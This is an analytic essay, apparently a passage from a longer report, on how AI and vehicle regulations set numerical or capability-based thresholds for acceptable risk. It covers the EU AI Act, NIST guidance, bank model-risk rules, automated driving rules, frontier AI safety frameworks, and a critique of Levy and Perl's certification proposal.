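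Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. These are technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows an adopted standard is legally presumed to comply. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote. They expect it to describe how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let providers, and ultimately enforcement agencies, decide which error rates are acceptable. Standards bodies usually avoid moral questions, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across such different uses.

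A provider may not sell a high-risk system that fails the requirements, and national authorities can fine a provider that does up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But none of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites the late arrival of standards as one reason.

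The amended law also has a grace period. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system into service before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A bank that installs its lending system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without setting the thresholds that Article 9 requires.

### Guidance in the United States

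The main American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so an organisation that follows it sets and documents its own, then checks that a system's residual risk stays within that tolerance. If the risk is unacceptable, the organisation should stop developing or using the system until it can manage the risk.

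The framework has the structure of an acceptance rule but doesn't specify a numerical limit. A bank could set the limit as a percentile budget, or it could just write "low". Nobody enforces the choice, because the framework is voluntary. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also contrasts this with the EU's binding duties.

Banks have had more specific guidance since 2011, when supervisors issued a letter on model risk known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies as SR 26-2, replaced it in April. The new guidance describes validating a model, generally before its first use, and then comparing its outputs with real outcomes. If the errors persistently fall outside the bank's own "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

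The bank therefore sets the number and faces few consequences for setting a poor one. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank with an urgent business need may even use a model before validating it, preferably with tighter limits or closer monitoring. The guidance is much looser than the Basel rules for trading models, under which supervisors fix the percentile and count the exceptions.

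The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers a conventional statistical model that scores loan applications, but not an AI agent that does the same job by reading applications and following a prompt, even though the agent is probably harder to test. The Federal Reserve says only that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for such tools.

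The revised guidance goes further than most AI rules by recommending that banks assess the combined risk of all their models, including the chance that shared data or assumptions make several fail together. But each bank looks only at its own models, so these assessments don't reveal failures that many banks share.

### Comparing a car with a careful driver

Regulators of automated driving have been more willing to define a pass mark. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and the benchmark for "preventable" is a competent and careful human driver.

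The regulation includes a numerical model of how this driver responds when a car cuts in from the next lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the model driver would avoid the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. A manufacturer whose system fails cannot get approval to sell the car.

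This rule sets a worst-case limit over a set of conditions, and the model of a careful driver determines which conditions are in the set. It allows no preventable collisions, so the regulators did not need to know how often drivers cut in. But it does not limit total harm. A system could match the model driver in every test and still have more accidents than people do in situations that the tests leave out.

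The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. Because the figure is an expected rate and not a percentile, it would not distinguish single deaths spread over many years from one fault that killed dozens of people on the same day.

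To confirm the figure at 95% confidence by driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. Regulators also rely on simulation, track tests and audits of the manufacturer's safety process.

### Frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models worry mainly about catastrophes that have never happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to make, so they have no loss records to work from. The rules they follow therefore set thresholds mostly for what a model can do rather than for how much harm it is likely to cause.

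The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's separate duties for these models. Its safety and security chapter requires a company to define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The criteria are normally tiers based on measurable capabilities, and the company must allow a safety margin. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed as planned and must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model.

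Companies following the code also estimate how probable and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. A company could therefore write a percentile budget into its criteria, but the code does not require one.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to such harm considerably more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must put in place safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

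The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar structure. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached that threshold needed stronger security and stronger protection against misuse.

One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is progress at five times the 2024 pace. Anthropic's was making roughly two years of progress, at the past pace, in one year. These thresholds measure the pace of progress, and none of the three documents gives a percentile of harm or a tolerated rate of it.

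The difference matters most after a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 10,000 people a year try to get its help with a weapon. Safeguards that stop 99% let 100 through, and safeguards that stop 99.99% let one through. If a policy calls only for "sufficient" safeguards, the company decides case by case which rate is enough, and outsiders cannot check that decision against a stated limit.

The companies have nevertheless borrowed from statistical testing the idea that a system must be shown to be below the limit. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not established that it had. An acceptance test likewise rejects a system when the upper bound on its rate is above the limit, even though the true rate may be below it.

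OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Risk is therefore measured relative to what other companies are already doing, whereas a fixed limit on harm would apply regardless of how competitors behaved.

### A proposal to let an authority set the rate

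Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority, rather than developers, set the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs for which it must hold. A statistical test would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would receive a certificate only if that bound was no higher than δ. A significant update to the system or a change in its use would require a new test.

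Separating the two stages is attractive because different people should handle them. Engineers can estimate how often a braking system misses a pedestrian, but they have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. Levy and Perl also want δ to be published with reasons, so that the people at risk can challenge it.

The test relies on two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the inside of the model. For a system that looks for pedestrians, it works as follows:

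1. Take an image in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare.
2. For each copy, record how much confidence the system gives to its strongest wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transform them mathematically if they don't.
4. Use the fitted distribution to calculate the probability that a wrong answer becomes confident enough to count as a failure.
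5. Repeat this for many images, average the probabilities, and add a margin for sampling error.

The normal distribution lets the method estimate small probabilities from few runs. Suppose the wrong answers have an average score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and a score of 0.50 counts as a failure. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, the probability of scoring that high is about 3 in 10 million. The testers can calculate this from 1,000 copies without seeing a failure.

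They are then assuming the bell curve holds far beyond their data. If one copy in 100,000 triggers a different kind of error, a sample of 1,000 copies will miss it 99% of the time, and the scores will still look normal. The true failure rate would be at least 30 times the calculated one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system can be certified.

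Levy and Perl report that the scores often fail the normality check when language models receive text with typing errors. In one such experiment, the method still came close, estimating that the model's answers held up in 94.44% and 93.94% of cases when the exact figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. The second estimate was too favourable by a tenth of a percentage point. An error of that size is harmless if the tolerance is 5%, but it is a million times as large as a tolerance of one in a billion.

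When the check fails, Levy and Perl suggest either testing every possible input, which is rarely practical, or narrowing the range of inputs until the scores become normal. Narrowing the range weakens their proposal that the authority choose inputs to match real use. If a language model will receive typing errors, a certificate that covers only synonyms does not show how the model handles them.

They overlook a simpler fallback. The counting tests described earlier need no assumption about the shape of the scores.

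### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic emergency braking system. They take aviation's target of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. If glare is present 5% of the time, scratches 1% and noise always, one possible division is

5% × 4 + 1% × 20 + 100% × 0.6 = 1 failure per billion hours.

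The rarer a condition is, the more often the system is allowed to fail when that condition occurs. This again allocates risk across conditions, and it would give engineers a definite target for each one.

Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept, but they report no tested system, number of images or failure rate, and they leave a trial on a real system to future work. Their method also needs many images to meet the target they chose, because it sets its margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that they call notoriously conservative. The table compares the number of images the method needs for 99% confidence, even if every image has an estimated failure probability of zero, with the number of clean runs a simple count would need.

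| Tolerance | Simple count | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 922 |
| 1% | 459 | 23,026 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| One in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

At a million images per second, the last test would take about 73,000 years.

The units don't match either. The target is a rate per hour, but the test gives a failure probability per image, and a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. The procedure also starts only from images that the system already classifies correctly. If the system misses 1% of pedestrians in perfect conditions, the calculation leaves those misses out, and the certificate shows only how stable the correct answers are.

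The comparison with aviation is of limited help. Aviation regulators do not ask for a failure probability for software errors. Levy and Perl also claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's standard, but their source dates from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The flight control software in those crashes did what its specification required, but the specification was flawed. A test against a badly chosen δ or range of inputs would have the same weakness.

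### Is there really no measurable threshold?

Levy and Perl base their case for the proposal on the claim that no major framework specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a way to verify it. This is correct for NIST's framework but only partly correct for the AI Act. They discuss the Act's Article 9 but not its sentence on testing, which, once it applies, requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance.

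The Act lacks a numerical threshold chosen by someone other than the provider, and a method for showing that a system meets it. This gap is smaller than the one Levy and Perl describe, and the law may need less change than they suggest. A harmonised standard could require a confidence level and a minimum number of runs without fixing any failure rate. Authorities could also recommend thresholds for one use at a time.

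Levy and Perl also say that no major jurisdiction has yet set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. The EU's figure for automated vehicles is a counterexample, although it is only indicative. It exists because road accidents are easy to count and regulators have decades of records about human drivers. Records of loan decisions and exam marking are much poorer, and this lack of good records is the main practical obstacle to setting numerical thresholds outside driving.

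### Should regulators set numbers at all?

The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it is hard to define a 95th percentile of lost dignity or privacy. Tolerating a set rate of unlawful discrimination would be objectionable even if someone could measure it. Levy and Perl exclude fairness from their certificate and leave it to other instruments.

Supporters of numerical limits can accept this and still want limits on harms that can be counted, such as wrongful refusals or missed pedestrians, and outright prohibitions for the rest. Refusing to state a rate for the countable harms does not eliminate them. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which they see as an implicit decision to accept some deaths in exchange for mobility.

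The comparison with traffic law also supports the case against numerical limits on harm. A speed limit applies to something that drivers can control and the police can measure, and no traffic law states how many deaths are tolerable. Frontier developers' capability thresholds similarly limit something testers can observe now instead of a harm they cannot estimate. A numerical limit on some harms may also lead providers to neglect the others, since only the measured ones affect approval. Prohibitions reduce this neglect only where a regulator can describe the forbidden act.

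Another objection is false precision. The meaning of "one failure in a billion hours" depends on what counts as a failure and which conditions the testers included, so the guarantee may be weaker than it sounds. In the earlier example of a program that recognises cats and dogs, two testers could correctly measure 94% and 86% for the same software. Officials may also stop looking for problems once a system has its certificate.

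A regulator can reduce this risk by publishing the confidence level and test conditions along with the number. People can at least refute a stated rate with data, which they cannot do with a claim that the risk is "acceptable". If a provider claims that its lending system exceeds its limit in at most 5% of months, and the system exceeds it in eight of the first 20, the claim is almost certainly false.

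Lack of data is a harder objection to answer. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) argues that regulators often lack both the evidence and the expertise to judge how AI systems behave. Firms may have little incentive to produce evidence that would reveal harm. Their records also show only what a system did, not what it would have done if an applicant had been older or phrased a request differently.

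Some areas have no regulator to apply a threshold. According to the Society, neither of England's two main education regulators has an explicit mandate to assess the reliability of AI tutors. The financial regulator supervises the advice that firms give, but usually not the AI tools they use to produce it.

The Society recommends giving regulators the power to make firms generate evidence, hiring more statisticians, and making one part of government responsible for finding gaps between regulators. It also calls one-off approval a weak form of oversight, because systems and their surroundings keep changing. It proposes no numerical threshold, but its recommendations would do more for percentile budgets than a number alone would, because regulators need data to check whether firms are keeping to a limit.

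The Royal Statistical Society suggests that an organisation have a defined method for checking that an updated model meets the standard of the one it replaces. Organisations can do this before anyone agrees on an acceptable rate, because it only requires comparing the two models on the same cases, much as an automated car is compared with a careful driver. But if the test cannot detect a fall of half a percentage point in accuracy, ten updates could each pass and together lower accuracy by five points. Comparing each new model with the first one accepted, as well as with its predecessor, would prevent most of that decline.

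For the lending system, a numerical threshold is workable because the bank can count large losses and, with more effort, wrongful refusals. A national authority would struggle to set one dollar limit for every bank, since a loss that ruins a small lender hardly affects a large one. It could instead fix the percentile and the confidence level, let each bank propose its own limit, and require the bank to publish that limit with its reasons. The AI Act already requires providers to set thresholds before testing, but it does not generally require them to disclose these to loan applicants.
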